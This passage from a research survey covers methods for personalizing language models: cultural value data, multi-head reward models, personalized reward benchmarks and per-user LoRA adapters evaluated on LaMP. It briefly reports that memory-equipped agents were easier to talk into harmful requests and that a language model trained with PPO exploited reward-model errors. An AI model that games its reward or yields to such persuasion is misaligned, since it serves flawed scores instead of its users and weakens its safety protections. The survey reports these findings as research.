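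Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals*, collected data that show the difference. Their dataset, Re³Culture, has more than 700 participants from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants answered standard questionnaires about their values, then chose realistic situations they considered culturally important. For each situation, they ranked the values that mattered and wrote a response, once for what they personally believed and once for what they thought their community expected.

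The two sets of answers were similar but not the same. When language models simulated the participants, the simulated values were closer to the perceived expectations than to the personal views in nearly every culture tested. A knowledge graph written by a language model could easily have the same bias, because people write most about the most visible norms.

Survey profiles were also poor predictors of how people ranked values in specific situations. Yao and colleagues took pairs of values that a participant had ranked in a real situation and checked whether the participant's own questionnaire answers gave the same order. The orders matched 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. A language model had to translate the participants' chosen values into the questionnaire's categories, which may have weakened the match. But priorities also changed with the subject. Conformity outweighed self-direction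 on questions about law and rights, but the order reversed, by three to one, on personal life choices. A fixed survey vector added to a hidden state can't produce this reversal by itself.

One vector per country would also miss much of the variation in values, because differences between demographic groups within a culture averaged 0.306, close to the 0.354 between cultures.

The study also compared kinds of training signal. In PRISM conversations about values or controversial subjects, only 11.4% of users' written feedback cited agreement with their values as a reason for preferring a response, while 55.7% cited helpfulness and 29.5% cited factual accuracy. Users didn't cite value agreement steadily more often as the values expressed in the two responses diverged. Yao and colleagues conclude that developers should ask people to rank their values explicitly instead of inferring them from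 preferences. A language-model judge found that 95.3% of participants' responses fitted their rankings, and 84.5% did after the researchers swapped the top two values. Participants wrote each response to follow the ranking they had just given, so a good fit was likely, and the researchers did not train a model on the rankings in this test.

A developer who wants to satisfy users could draw another conclusion from the same figures. If people choose answers mainly because they are useful and accurate, better cultural facts could make a model more popular without bringing it closer to people's values. A model that represented those values perfectly might gain little in ordinary comparisons.

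None of these studies tests whether people prefer the answers of a language model that has been given survey or graph embeddings. CuMA comes closest, since Sun and colleagues tested it on users' recorded choices, but its profile vector came from a general text encoder, and it differs from competing methods in more than that vector. A direct test would give one model cultural facts as text, another the same facts as vectors, and a third random vectors. People from the culture would then compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

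## Reward models with several components, tested on pairwise preferences

People's choices between two answers show what they want from an assistant more directly than ratings, surveys or lists of customs do. Several teams have split the reward model into components and measured how often it picks the answer a given user preferred (random guessing gives 50%).

### Merged weights and hidden user types

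*Rewarded soups* (2023) introduced a simple way to build one model per user without training one per user. A developer fine-tunes several copies of the same model, each on a different reward, such as accuracy or brevity, and then averages their weights:

$$\theta(\lambda)=\sum_t \lambda_t\,\theta_t,\qquad \lambda_t\ge 0,\quad \sum_t\lambda_t=1$$

Someone who cares twice as much about accuracy as about brevity gets a model that is two thirds the accuracy copy and one third the brevity copy. The method relies on the empirical finding that averages of networks fine-tuned from a common starting point tend to work, though no theory fully guarantees this. Personalized Soups, also from 2023, applied merging to users who differ in the expertise, detail and style they want.

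Few users could state their $\lambda$ as numbers, so Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, infer it from choices between two answers. They assume each choice follows a Bradley–Terry model of the weighted differences between the answers' rewards, and use the average of the plausible weightings. They tested this on summaries of radiology reports, image captions and stories, with libraries of 16 to 29 LoRA adapters. After 100 comparisons from each simulated persona, the merged models beat an equal blend in 91.7%, 77.1% and 64.3% of decided comparisons. In most of these tests, a language model playing the persona both made the choices and judged the results. A plain maximum-likelihood estimate of the weights often produced answers that the personas liked better, so the gain came from learning the weights, regardless of how the method handled uncertainty.

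Merging also requires someone to define the rewards in advance. Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, infers a hidden user type instead. An encoder takes some of a user's past comparisons and outputs a normal distribution over a vector $z$, and a second network scores answers using the prompt, the answer and a sample of $z$. As in DEM-MoE, a penalty pulls every user's distribution towards a common default. If the penalty dominates, every user gets the default distribution and the second network learns to score answers without using $z$, so all users share the same reward model.

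*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with others on Qwen3-0.6B. Besides PRISM, it uses PersonalLLM, which contains simulated users, and TL;DR, which contains real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts.

| Accuracy | PersonalLLM (most diverse users) | TL;DR | PRISM |
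|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward model | 90.4% | 60.9% | 60.1% |
| Variational preference learning | 86.6% | 57.7% | 59.2% |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 95.3% | 62.9% | 61.8% |

Variational preference learning did worse than the shared model on all three. Lee and colleagues' method, which gives each user a weighted blend of shared reward functions and tracks how uncertain the weights are, gained less than 2 points on PRISM. Removing either of two terms from its training loss lowered its PRISM accuracy to 58.2%, below the shared model, so giving each user their own weights was not enough alone. Real preferences were hard for every method to predict. The shared model's log loss on PRISM was 0.686 nats, barely better than the 0.693 of a coin toss.

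### How MiCRo learns its heads and its router

MiCRo, the method behind the theorem on pooled reward models, also finds its components in ordinary comparisons. It starts from a frozen reward model with 3 billion weights and adds $K$ reward heads, each a single linear layer that turns the model's representation of an answer into a score. A small router reads the prompt and assigns the heads weights $f_k(x)$ that sum to 1. The predicted probability that someone prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

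$$P(a\succ b\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,a)-r_k(x,b)\big)$$

Training maximizes the probability of the observed choices. For each comparison, the heads that already score the chosen answer higher contribute more to the total probability, so they get more weight in the update. Small random differences between heads can therefore grow into different preferences. A further term rewards equal weights to keep one head from dominating.

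The prompt alone seldom reveals what a user wants. A request for a web page layout could come from a beginner or an engineer. In its second stage, MiCRo adds a line of context to the prompt, for example that the user wants clear instructions that are easy to follow. The heads stay frozen, and the router learns from 50 comparisons with context for each criterion. The Hedge rule sets its targets:

$$\omega_k^{\text{new}}=\frac{\omega_k\,e^{-L_k/\tau}}{\sum_j \omega_j\,e^{-L_j/\tau}},\qquad L_k=-\ln p_k$$

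Here $\omega_k$ is head $k$'s current weight, $p_k$ is the probability it gave to the answer the user chose, and $\tau$ is a temperature that controls how sharply the weights react. Suppose three heads start with equal weights:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the chosen answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Loss $L_k$ | 0.22 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| New weight, $\tau=1$ | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
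| New weight, $\tau=0.001$ | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When $\tau=1$, $e^{-L_k}$ equals $p_k$, and the update is Bayes' rule. The router is then trained to output the new weights for this prompt and context, so that similar requests later activate the same heads.

Shen and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.001 or 0.0001. At 0.001, head 1's advantage over head 2 is a factor of $(0.8/0.5)^{1000}$, so head 1 gets all the weight, almost regardless of the earlier weights. In effect, each comparison counts only toward the head that gave the right answer the highest probability.

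This can favour an overconfident head over an accurate one. Suppose head A gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.99 in 60% of comparisons and 0.01 in the rest, while head B always gives it 0.9. Head A gets 60% of the votes. If the router learns weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the mixture gives the chosen answer a probability of $0.6\times0.01+0.4\times0.9=0.366$ where head A is wrong, so the mixture is wrong there too. The mixture's accuracy is 60%, while head B alone would reach 100%.

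### MiCRo's accuracy on rating criteria

Shen and colleagues used three datasets. HelpSteer2 has human ratings of answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and Shen and colleagues turned these ratings into comparisons. RPR has pairs of answers where the better answer depends on a stated criterion, such as scientific rigour or humour. Preference-700K pools comparisons from many earlier datasets. The baselines include a single reward head and a mixture whose weights are the same for every prompt.

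| Training data | Test data | Single head | Fixed mixture | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| RPR | RPR | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% |
| Preference-700K | RPR | 80.0% | 79.0% | 81.1% |

ArmoRM, a model with 8 billion weights trained on more than 500,000 detailed ratings, scored 84.0% on RPR and 71.1% on HelpSteer2.

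Much of MiCRo's 16-point lead after training on RPR comes from a weak baseline. The RPR training set mixes comparisons made under opposing criteria, apparently without stating the criteria, so a single head gets contradictory labels. The same kind of head scored 80.0% on the same test after training on Preference-700K. With that training data, MiCRo led by only one point, and the single head was more accurate on three of the nine criteria. With 699 test comparisons, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

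The router seems to be the weak part of MiCRo. After training on RPR, one of the ten heads was right about creativity 90% of the time, but the routed model was right only 63% of the time, below the 68% of a model with a single head. The heads also overlap a lot, since six score high on creativity and low on clarity, and three do the reverse.

In MiCRo's tests on unfamiliar data, what Shen and colleagues call "unseen users" are rating criteria. A person may want rigour in a medical answer and humour in a birthday speech, and neither criterion represents a country or a community. The results are therefore evidence about steering a reward model with a stated criterion. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that few public datasets contain enough information about users to test more than this.

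### Sparser routing and the value of stating the criterion

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, examined what MiCRo's heads learn. On a dataset with known subject categories, the router gave all the heads almost equal weight, whatever the prompt. The heads' judgments were fairly similar, with an average correlation of 0.53. The routing was even because the term that rewards equal weights applies to each prompt separately. Wang and colleagues replaced that term with penalties for using many heads on a single prompt, for using heads unequally over a whole batch, and for similarity between the heads' judgments. The average correlation fell to 0.01, and the heads began to specialise.

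They then trained on Preference-700K and adapted only the router, using 50 comparisons for each of seven RPR criteria. The sparse version gained 25.8 points to reach 72.1%, while MiCRo gained 9.4 points to reach 53.3%. On five simulated users from PersonalLLM, the sparse version gained 2.5 points and MiCRo lost 0.9. The advantage on RPR nearly disappeared when the training data came from LMArena, a site where visitors compare chatbots. The sparse version then reached 79.2%, compared with 78.7% for an ordinary mixture and 80.0% for an ensemble of 20 reward models with adjustable weights.

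Comparing the two papers suggests a much simpler remedy, which is to state the criterion in the prompt. Wang and colleagues' single reward head scored 45.2% on the seven criteria, apparently without seeing which one applied. Shen and colleagues stated the criterion in the prompt, and a single head with the same base model and training dataset averaged 79.0% on the same seven criteria. The papers may differ in other details, but stating the criterion seems to have helped more than using a set of specialised experts and 50 comparisons. The experts remain useful when users can't or won't say what they want.

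After training on Preference-700K, the specialised heads still corresponded to subjects, such as competition mathematics, computer code, personal advice and requests for help with crimes, rather than to kinds of people.

### Room for personalization

Whether personal components can help depends partly on how much people disagree. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the possible gain, or "room for personalization", as the gap between a shared model's accuracy and individual users' consistency. Consistency sets the limit because no model can reliably predict choices that a person would reverse the next day.

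They suggest that people's consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9, a figure borrowed from the reliability of questionnaires. If this means that someone asked twice gives the same answer 90% of the time, the best possible accuracy is between 90% and 95%, depending on how the inconsistency is spread across pairs. A person who picks their usual favourite with probability $p$ on every pair repeats their choice with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which equals 0.9 when $p$ is about 0.95, so the best accuracy is about 95%. If they are certain about 80% of pairs and toss a coin on the others, the best accuracy is 90%.

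Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets. P-SOUPS, from Personalized Soups, has six simulated users with opposing preferences. Personal-LLM, which Lee and colleagues also used, has eight simulated users in this comparison, each an existing reward model. The TL;DR data come from the five people who judged the most summaries.

| | P-SOUPS | Personal-LLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
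| Pairs on which any users disagree | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Choices that match the majority's, by user | 51–59% | 33–93% | 81–87% |
| **Accuracy of each method** | | | |
| Existing reward model, no further training | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| One shared model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| User's ID in the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| Similar past choices in the prompt | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| Variational preference learning | 62% | 74% | 64% |
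| Group preference optimization | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| One model per user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Shared model with a learned user embedding | 86% | 88% | 68% |

The widest gap Dong and colleagues highlight is 36 points, for example, between the user embedding and the ID in the prompt on P-SOUPS. The embedding, which uses one shared network, beat separate models by up to 6 points.

The form of the user information mattered, because an ID in the prompt identifies the user just as well as an embedding does. The embedding model is also trained to predict each choice without user information, which may have stabilised it. IDs in the prompt did help in the rating experiments, so their failure here is probably not general.

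On TL;DR, the best method beat the shared model by only 4 points. The people in this dataset agreed with the majority at least 81% of the time, though each person's own vote counts towards that majority. A shared model that predicted the majority perfectly would therefore score at least 17 points above the actual shared model's 64%. For these people, better training of the shared model would help far more than personalization.

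Average accuracy also doesn't show how well each method predicts minority preferences. One Personal-LLM user disagreed with the majority on two thirds of pairs. The shared model predicted that user's choices 35% of the time, the embedding model 57%, the user's own model 71%, and group preference optimization, which learns to adapt from a few examples, 81%. Variational preference learning had identical accuracy to the shared model for all eight users, as it would if its hidden variable had no effect.

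The test conditions favour separate models, because even the smallest training sets had 1,000 comparisons per user, more than 50 times the median in PRISM. For new simulated users with only 30 comparisons each, group preference optimization reached 83%, close to the 85% reached by models trained on a user's full data. Real people may be less predictable, since the simulated users in two of the three datasets never contradict themselves. The base model, Llama 2 7B from 2023, is also old, which may explain why adding past choices to the prompt did no better than guessing.

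### The safety cost

Dong and colleagues warn that personalizing a reward model can reduce its performance on safety and reasoning by up to 20%, which they call a "personalization tax". They took a reward model that was already good at both, fine-tuned it, and measured it again with RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is clearly better.

| RewardBench score | Before | Shared model | User's ID in the prompt | One model per user |
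|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, after Personal-LLM | 92% | 83% | 83% | 88% |
| Safety, after P-SOUPS | 92% | 70% | 70% | 82% |
| Reasoning, after Personal-LLM | 84% | 75% | 75% | 83% |
| Reasoning, after P-SOUPS | 84% | 58% | 54% | 77% |

Personalization doesn't appear to cause these losses, because the shared model, which has no personalization, lost more than the individual models in every row. Fine-tuning on preferences about style seems to erase some of the model's earlier safety training, and contradictory preferences make the loss worse. Mixing safety examples into the training data would test this explanation.

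Personalizing a model through its prompt or memory has its own drawbacks. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that agents with harmless memories of a user were easier to talk into most kinds of harmful request than agents without memory. Detailed memories had a larger effect than abstract ones. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how many useful options a model mentions. GPT-5.4-mini scored 86.5 without personal information, 46.9 with a user profile, and 39.1 with a profile and retrieved history. In *PrefDisco* (2025), where models had to ask users about their preferences before answering, 29% of personalized answers were worse than generic ones, and mathematical reasoning got worse in every model.

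### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer reward models. It used 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society from LaMP-QA, a dataset that pairs each user's question with their earlier posts and a list of what they wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to satisfy the list and another to avoid it. Annotators rated how well the answers met the user's wishes, and the average scores were about 4.9 out of 5 for the first kind and 1.5 for the second.

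The answers differed less in general quality, but on questions about society, the preferred answers still had an average helpfulness score of 4.97, compared with 4.30 for the others. A model can therefore do better than chance without knowing anything about the user.

The best result was 75.9%, from Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written the answers. The general models saw no user profile in the main tests, so this score measures how well a general judge can guess what a user wants. When Gemini 3 Flash received the user's actual list, it was right 98–99% of the time, so the difficulty is in working out the list. Adding a user's raw history to the prompt made general reward models worse. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to predict the list from the history. This reversed the drop and often raised the score above the original.

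Reward models built for personalization mostly did worse than general ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, variational preference learning scored between 58% and 67% in the three subject areas. A general reward model of the same size, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored between 67% and 72%. Adding a user profile to variational preference learning raised two of its three scores, by 3 and 4 points.

This comparison disadvantages the personalized designs, since the benchmark has only one question per user and Ma and colleagues trained those designs on data from different people. But an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, without the extra user profile, had the highest average, 70.4%, of all the models they fine-tuned.

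### From better predictions to better answers

Ma and colleagues tested whether six general reward models led to better answers from a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. In one test, each reward model chose the best of 16 generated answers. In the other, the researchers trained the language model on each reward model's scores with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. A larger Qwen model then scored the answers from 0 to 1 against the user's list. Before either step, the language model's answers scored 0.136.

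| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The most accurate reward model produced the best answers, but the least accurate one came second in both tests. The rank correlation between accuracy and answer quality was 0.26 for choosing among 16 answers and 0.37 for PPO. Ma and colleagues note that these correlations are higher than those for earlier personalized benchmarks, but with only six models, neither is distinguishable from chance.

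Training with two of the reward models made the language model worse. Ma and colleagues had switched off the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the language model could exploit errors in the scores. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) argues that personalized reward models are especially vulnerable to this because they are trained on little feedback.

Wang and colleagues trained language models on their sparse reward model after adapting it to creativity or to scientific rigour. An automated judge preferred these models to ones trained on the unadapted reward model by 53.0% to 45.5% for creativity and 52.0% to 44.5% for rigour. With 200 prompts, each lead is 15 comparisons, which could easily be chance. Lee and colleagues report that their method also chose better answers for PRISM users from several candidates than competing methods did.

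*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) found that the candidate answers a language model ordinarily generates already include some that suit the user well, but that choosing among them with general reward models achieves only a small part of the possible gain. A ranking model with about a million weights, which reuses the generator's hidden states, achieved most of the gain of fine-tuned reward models with billions of weights. Choosing this way still requires a trustworthy measure of what suits a user, and in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) the scores of trained reward models correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalized answers.

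## Adapters for individual users, tested on their past behaviour

A population can be as small as one person. Nobody then has to decide which groups matter, because a user's own records show how they behave. A reward model for each user can only score answers, so several teams have given each user an adapter that changes what the language model writes. But a new user may supply only one sentence of data, while a country can supply thousands of survey answers. Researchers have therefore made less and less of the adapter specific to each user, going from several million weights per user down to eight numbers.

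### What the LaMP tasks measure

Most of this work uses LaMP, a 2023 benchmark by Salemi and colleagues. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) describes it as the standard testbed for personalizing a model through its prompt. Each task gives the model a user's past records and a new item, and the model must reproduce what the user did with that item.

| Task | What the model predicts | Measure |
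|---|---|---|
| LaMP-1 | Which of two papers a researcher cited | Accuracy |
| LaMP-2M | Which of 15 tags a user gave a film | Accuracy |
| LaMP-2N | The category of a news article | Accuracy |
| LaMP-3 | The stars, from 1 to 5, that go with a user's product review | Average error |
| LaMP-4 | The headline a user wrote for an article | ROUGE-1 |
| LaMP-5 | The title a researcher gave a paper | ROUGE-1 |
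| LaMP-7 | A user's wording of a tweet | ROUGE-1 |

LaMP-6 uses private emails, so most researchers leave it out. In *Understanding the Role of User Profile* (2024), the average number of past records per user ranged from 18 for tweets to 287 for headlines.

ROUGE-1 measures how many words the model's text shares with the user's. Suppose a journalist wrote "Council delays bus lane vote". The headline "Vote on bus lane postponed" shares three of those five words and scores 0.6. "Council delays bus lane party" shares four and scores 0.8, although its meaning is wrong.

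A model can imitate someone well without giving them what they want. For example, a researcher who writes dull titles may ask for help because they want better ones. The rating task is also a weaker test of personalization than it seems, because the model is given the user's review, which contains most of the information needed to predict the stars. A model given no other information about the user is wrong by only about 0.2 stars on average.

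### A private adapter for each user

Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, gave each user a complete LoRA adapter. They call the design One PEFT Per User (OPPU). PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, means training adapters and similar small parts. They first trained Llama 2 7B on each task with other people's data and merged the result into the model. They then froze the model and trained a private adapter on each user's records. The test users were the 100 with the longest histories, which averaged 56 to 960 records depending on the task.

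The alternatives put the user's information in the prompt, either as one to four retrieved records or as a written profile. In the table, "best prompt" is the highest score among six such prompts, and "both" is the highest score from combining one of them with a private adapter.

| Task | Shared model | Private adapter alone | Best prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 65.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% | 79.7% |
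| News categories | 78.7% | 81.0% | 83.2% | 83.8% |
| Film tags | 47.8% | 60.0% | 62.2% | 64.8% |
| Ratings (average error) | 0.223 | 0.179 | 0.214 | 0.143 |
| Headlines | 0.186 | 0.191 | 0.198 | 0.199 |
| Paper titles | 0.476 | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.526 |
| Tweets | 0.527 | 0.539 | 0.577 | 0.581 |

Prompting beat the private adapter on five of the seven tasks. This comparison favours prompting because it uses the best of six prompts, but even prompting with a single retrieved record beat the adapter on news categories (82.0%) and tweets (0.568). Combining prompting with the adapter gave the best results on every task, though the adapter added almost nothing to the best prompt for headlines and tweets.

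Adding the adapter cut the average error in predicted ratings by a third, from 0.214 to 0.143, but the test had only 112 reviews. The predictions were wrong by a total of 24 stars without the adapter and 16 with it.

The adapter was more useful when a user's history contained nothing similar to the new question. Tan and colleagues simulated this by keeping only each user's 100 least relevant records. Retrieving one of these lowered accuracy on citations to 62.6%, below the shared model's, while the private adapter stayed at 68.3%. They acknowledge that each user appears in only one task. An adapter therefore learns how someone tags films or titles papers, which may be little help in predicting how they would want a medical question answered.

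### Adapters built from other people's

Training a full adapter for each user repeats a lot of work if users have much in common. Tan, Liu and Jiang (2024), in *Personalized Pieces*, collect adapters from some users, break them into pieces and train a gate for each piece. A new user's records then determine which pieces make up their adapter. Tan and colleagues report that this system, Per-Pcs, performs about as well as OPPU on six tasks and uses far fewer resources.

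Per-Pcs did less well in a later re-run by Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), who tested it alongside a competing design of their own in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*. On film tags, it reached 50.3%, compared with 47.0% for the shared model and 61.9% for OPPU. It also came closer to the shared model than to OPPU on the other four tasks they tested it on. On headlines, for example, it scored 0.187, compared with 0.186 for the shared model and 0.216 for OPPU.

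Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, skip training for new users altogether. Their system, Profile-to-PEFT or P2P, uses a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network. A language model first summarises the user's history. The system adds two past records similar to the current question, and a frozen encoder turns all this text into a vector $e_u$. The hypernetwork $f_\theta$ then produces both LoRA matrices for every place in the model that needs them:

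$$(A_{m,l},\,B_{m,l})=f_\theta\big([\,e_u;\,E_m;\,E_l\,]\big)$$

Here $E_m$ and $E_l$ are learned vectors that identify the weight matrix and the layer. During training, the system generates an adapter from a user's earlier records, measures how well the adapted model predicts their later ones, and adjusts $f_\theta$ to reduce the error. Generating an adapter takes 0.57 seconds, compared with about 20 seconds to train one. The hypernetwork takes seven and a half hours to train, so the method saves time overall only after about 1,450 users.

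The P2P evaluation covered randomly chosen users and unusual ones, whose profiles fell into small, isolated clusters far from the training users. The accuracy figures below are averages over three tasks, and the ROUGE-1 figures are averages over six writing tasks.

| | Random users: accuracy | ROUGE-1 | Rating error | Unusual users: accuracy | ROUGE-1 | Rating error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
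| One shared adapter | 52.2% | 0.295 | 0.398 | 53.6% | 0.295 | 0.410 |
| Whole history in the prompt | 57.5% | 0.310 | 0.344 | 57.5% | 0.334 | 0.290 |
| OPPU | 56.8% | 0.301 | 0.281 | 52.8% | 0.305 | 0.198 |
| P2P | 58.0% | 0.322 | 0.383 | 58.1% | 0.326 | 0.258 |

P2P was about half a point more accurate than a prompt containing the user's whole history, but the prompt did better at writing for unusual users. Unlike P2P, the prompted model apparently had no training on the tasks, so the comparison may understate what prompting can do. P2P's clearest advantage is speed. It answered in 40 milliseconds, while the long prompt took 462.

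Tan and colleagues also tested whether the generated adapters depended on the right user's profile. Shuffling the profiles among unusual users lowered accuracy from 58.1% to 53.5%, the level of the shared adapter, so the whole gain on those tasks depended on giving each user their own profile. On ratings, shuffling raised the error from 0.258 to 0.322, still well below the shared adapter's 0.410, so more than half of that gain didn't depend on the right profile. A second control, labelled "random user profile", lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points, and the paper's main text doesn't explain how it differs from shuffling.

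### Eight examples on a phone

A team at Google tested a similar idea for phones, which can run a small language model but rarely have the memory to fine-tune one. In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) use the phone's own model to turn eight of the user's past texts into a vector. Small networks then turn that vector into an adapter. Each network compresses the vector to 16 numbers, so every matrix in a user's adapter is in effect a blend of 16 shared matrices. For a model with a billion weights, the networks add 14 million weights and produce an adapter of 630,000. The phone can delete the networks once they have produced the adapter.

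On Amazon reviews and Reddit posts, the generated adapters gave 70–87% of users a higher ROUGE-1 score than one shared adapter did, but on paper titles the share was only 51–55%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The average gains on reviews and posts were small, at about 0.7 to 1.4 points out of 100, but they depended on whose examples were used. In one test on reviews, the shared adapter scored 33.1, the user's own examples raised this to 34.1, and another user's examples lowered it to 31.9. The privately trained adapters were a weaker baseline here than in the OPPU experiments because each was trained for only two steps on eight examples.

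A second measure, cross-entropy, gave a very different ranking. It is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to what the user actually wrote. In one test on Reddit posts, the generated adapters improved ROUGE-1 for 83% of users but cross-entropy for only 5%. Putting the same examples in the prompt improved ROUGE-1 for 41% and cross-entropy for 99%. Both measures compare the model with the same people's writing, so which method seems closer to the user can depend on the measure, even without considering users' own judgements.

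### One vector inside a shared adapter

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, don't generate any matrices for a new user. Their method, LatentPersonal, places a short user vector $z_u$ between the two matrices of one shared LoRA adapter:

$$\Delta W_u = B\,\mathrm{diag}(z_u)\,A$$

Each number in $z_u$ scales one direction of the adapter. In an adapter of rank 3, for example, the vector $(1,\,0,\,-0.5)$ keeps the first direction at full strength, switches off the second, and reverses and halves the third. An encoder infers $z_u$ from a few of the user's past exchanges. As in variational preference learning, a penalty pulls every user's vector towards a common default, which makes the encoder less likely to memorise details of particular conversations.

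The team tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, including PRISM. The scores below measure how well an answer's content suits the user, and the best competitor varies from cell to cell.

| Dataset | One example: best competitor | LatentPersonal | Eight examples: best competitor | LatentPersonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCUPID | 5.64 | 5.95 | 6.26 | 6.24 |
| PRISM | 4.15 | 4.28 | 5.84 | 5.79 |
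| PersonaMem | 5.97 | 6.14 | 6.40 | 6.42 |
| PIR | 4.28 | 4.38 | 6.67 | 6.58 |

LatentPersonal scored highest on all four datasets with one example. With eight, an ordinary private adapter or examples in the prompt did slightly better on three of them. On PRISM, the model without personalization scored 4.18, so one example from a real participant raised the score by at most 0.1 points.

The wording scores suggest that much of the early improvement doesn't come from learning about the user. On HiCUPID, the untrained model scored 0.161 on ROUGE-1, and an ordinary LoRA adapter trained on one example scored 0.389. A single exchange can teach a model the expected length and format, but it can hardly reveal enough about someone to double the score. LatentPersonal scored 0.416 with one example and the same with eight. The user vectors carry some individual information, since a user's own vector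 worked better than another user's or the average of all users' vectors.

### How much of a private adapter is personal

Sui and colleagues measured how much OPPU's private adapters have in common. They took the total change $D=BA$ that one user's adapter makes to a weight matrix. They then found the 32 output directions that best describe other users' adapters, collected them in a matrix $Q$, and calculated how much of the change lies along those directions:

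$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\lVert Q^\top D\rVert_F^2}{\lVert D\rVert_F^2}$$

The numerator and denominator are sums of squares, often called energy. If an adapter moved the output 3 units along a shared direction and 4 units along a direction outside the shared set, coverage would be $9/25$, or 36%.

The 32 directions, 0.8% of the 4,096 available, captured 54.1% to 67.9% of the energy in the adapters of users held out when the directions were chosen. As a control, the team pooled the training examples, assigned them at random to artificial users, and trained an adapter for each one.

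| Task | Directions from real users | Directions from artificial users | Arbitrary directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags | 54.1% | 37.7% | 0.8% |
| News categories | 62.1% | 41.1% | 0.8% |
| Paper titles | 67.9% | 53.6% | 0.8% |
| Tweets | 62.0% | 46.2% | 0.8% |

Directions learned from artificial users achieve two thirds to four fifths of the coverage of directions learned from real users, so most of the shared structure reflects the task and its data. The remaining 14 to 21 percentage points come from some recurring differences between real users.

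Some of the energy outside the shared directions is probably noise from training on few examples rather than personal variation. Two users can also share a direction but use it in opposite ways. Energy doesn't measure usefulness, either. In a separate analysis of corrections to the model's hidden states, eight shared directions captured 13–17% of the energy but kept 29–35% of what a user's history contributed to predicting their later answers.

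The same team tested whether the shared directions help a given user consistently. They calculated how strengthening each of eight directions would affect the model's error on different questions. The rankings of the directions were more similar for two questions from the same user than for questions from different users, with correlations of 0.15 versus 0.01 for film tags and 0.40 versus 0.06 for news. But differences between questions from the same user still accounted for 83% of the variation for film tags and 61% for news. A single fixed adapter, whether for a person or a country, can't adjust to these differences. Yao and colleagues similarly found that the order of people's values changed with the subject.

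### Eight numbers per user

Sui and colleagues built their own design, LINEUP, on these findings. It has a bank of 32 small LoRA adapters, called factors, which all training users share. A new user's history selects candidates from the bank, and the current question determines how four of them combine. The only part that LINEUP trains for each user is a code $c_u$ of eight numbers, which shifts the model's hidden state:

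$$D_{u,x}=\sum_{k\in\mathcal{A}} w_k F_k,\qquad h'=h+V c_u$$

Here $F_k$ is a factor, $w_k$ is its weight for this user and question, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of four active factors, and the matrix $V$ is the same for everyone. The first guess at $c_u$ comes from the user's history, and ten training steps refine it. In the same experiment, OPPU trains 4.19 million weights per user.

All the methods in this comparison used Llama 2 7B. Retrieval here means adding one past record to the prompt.

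| Task | Shared model | Retrieval | OPPU | P2P | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags | 47.0% | 55.2% | 61.9% | 52.1% | 64.5% |
| News categories | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.1% | 80.4% | 82.2% |
| Ratings (average error) | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.215 | 0.152 |
| Headlines | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.216 | 0.213 | 0.222 |
| Paper titles | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.518 | 0.564 |
| Tweets | 0.520 | 0.561 | 0.564 | 0.548 | 0.594 |

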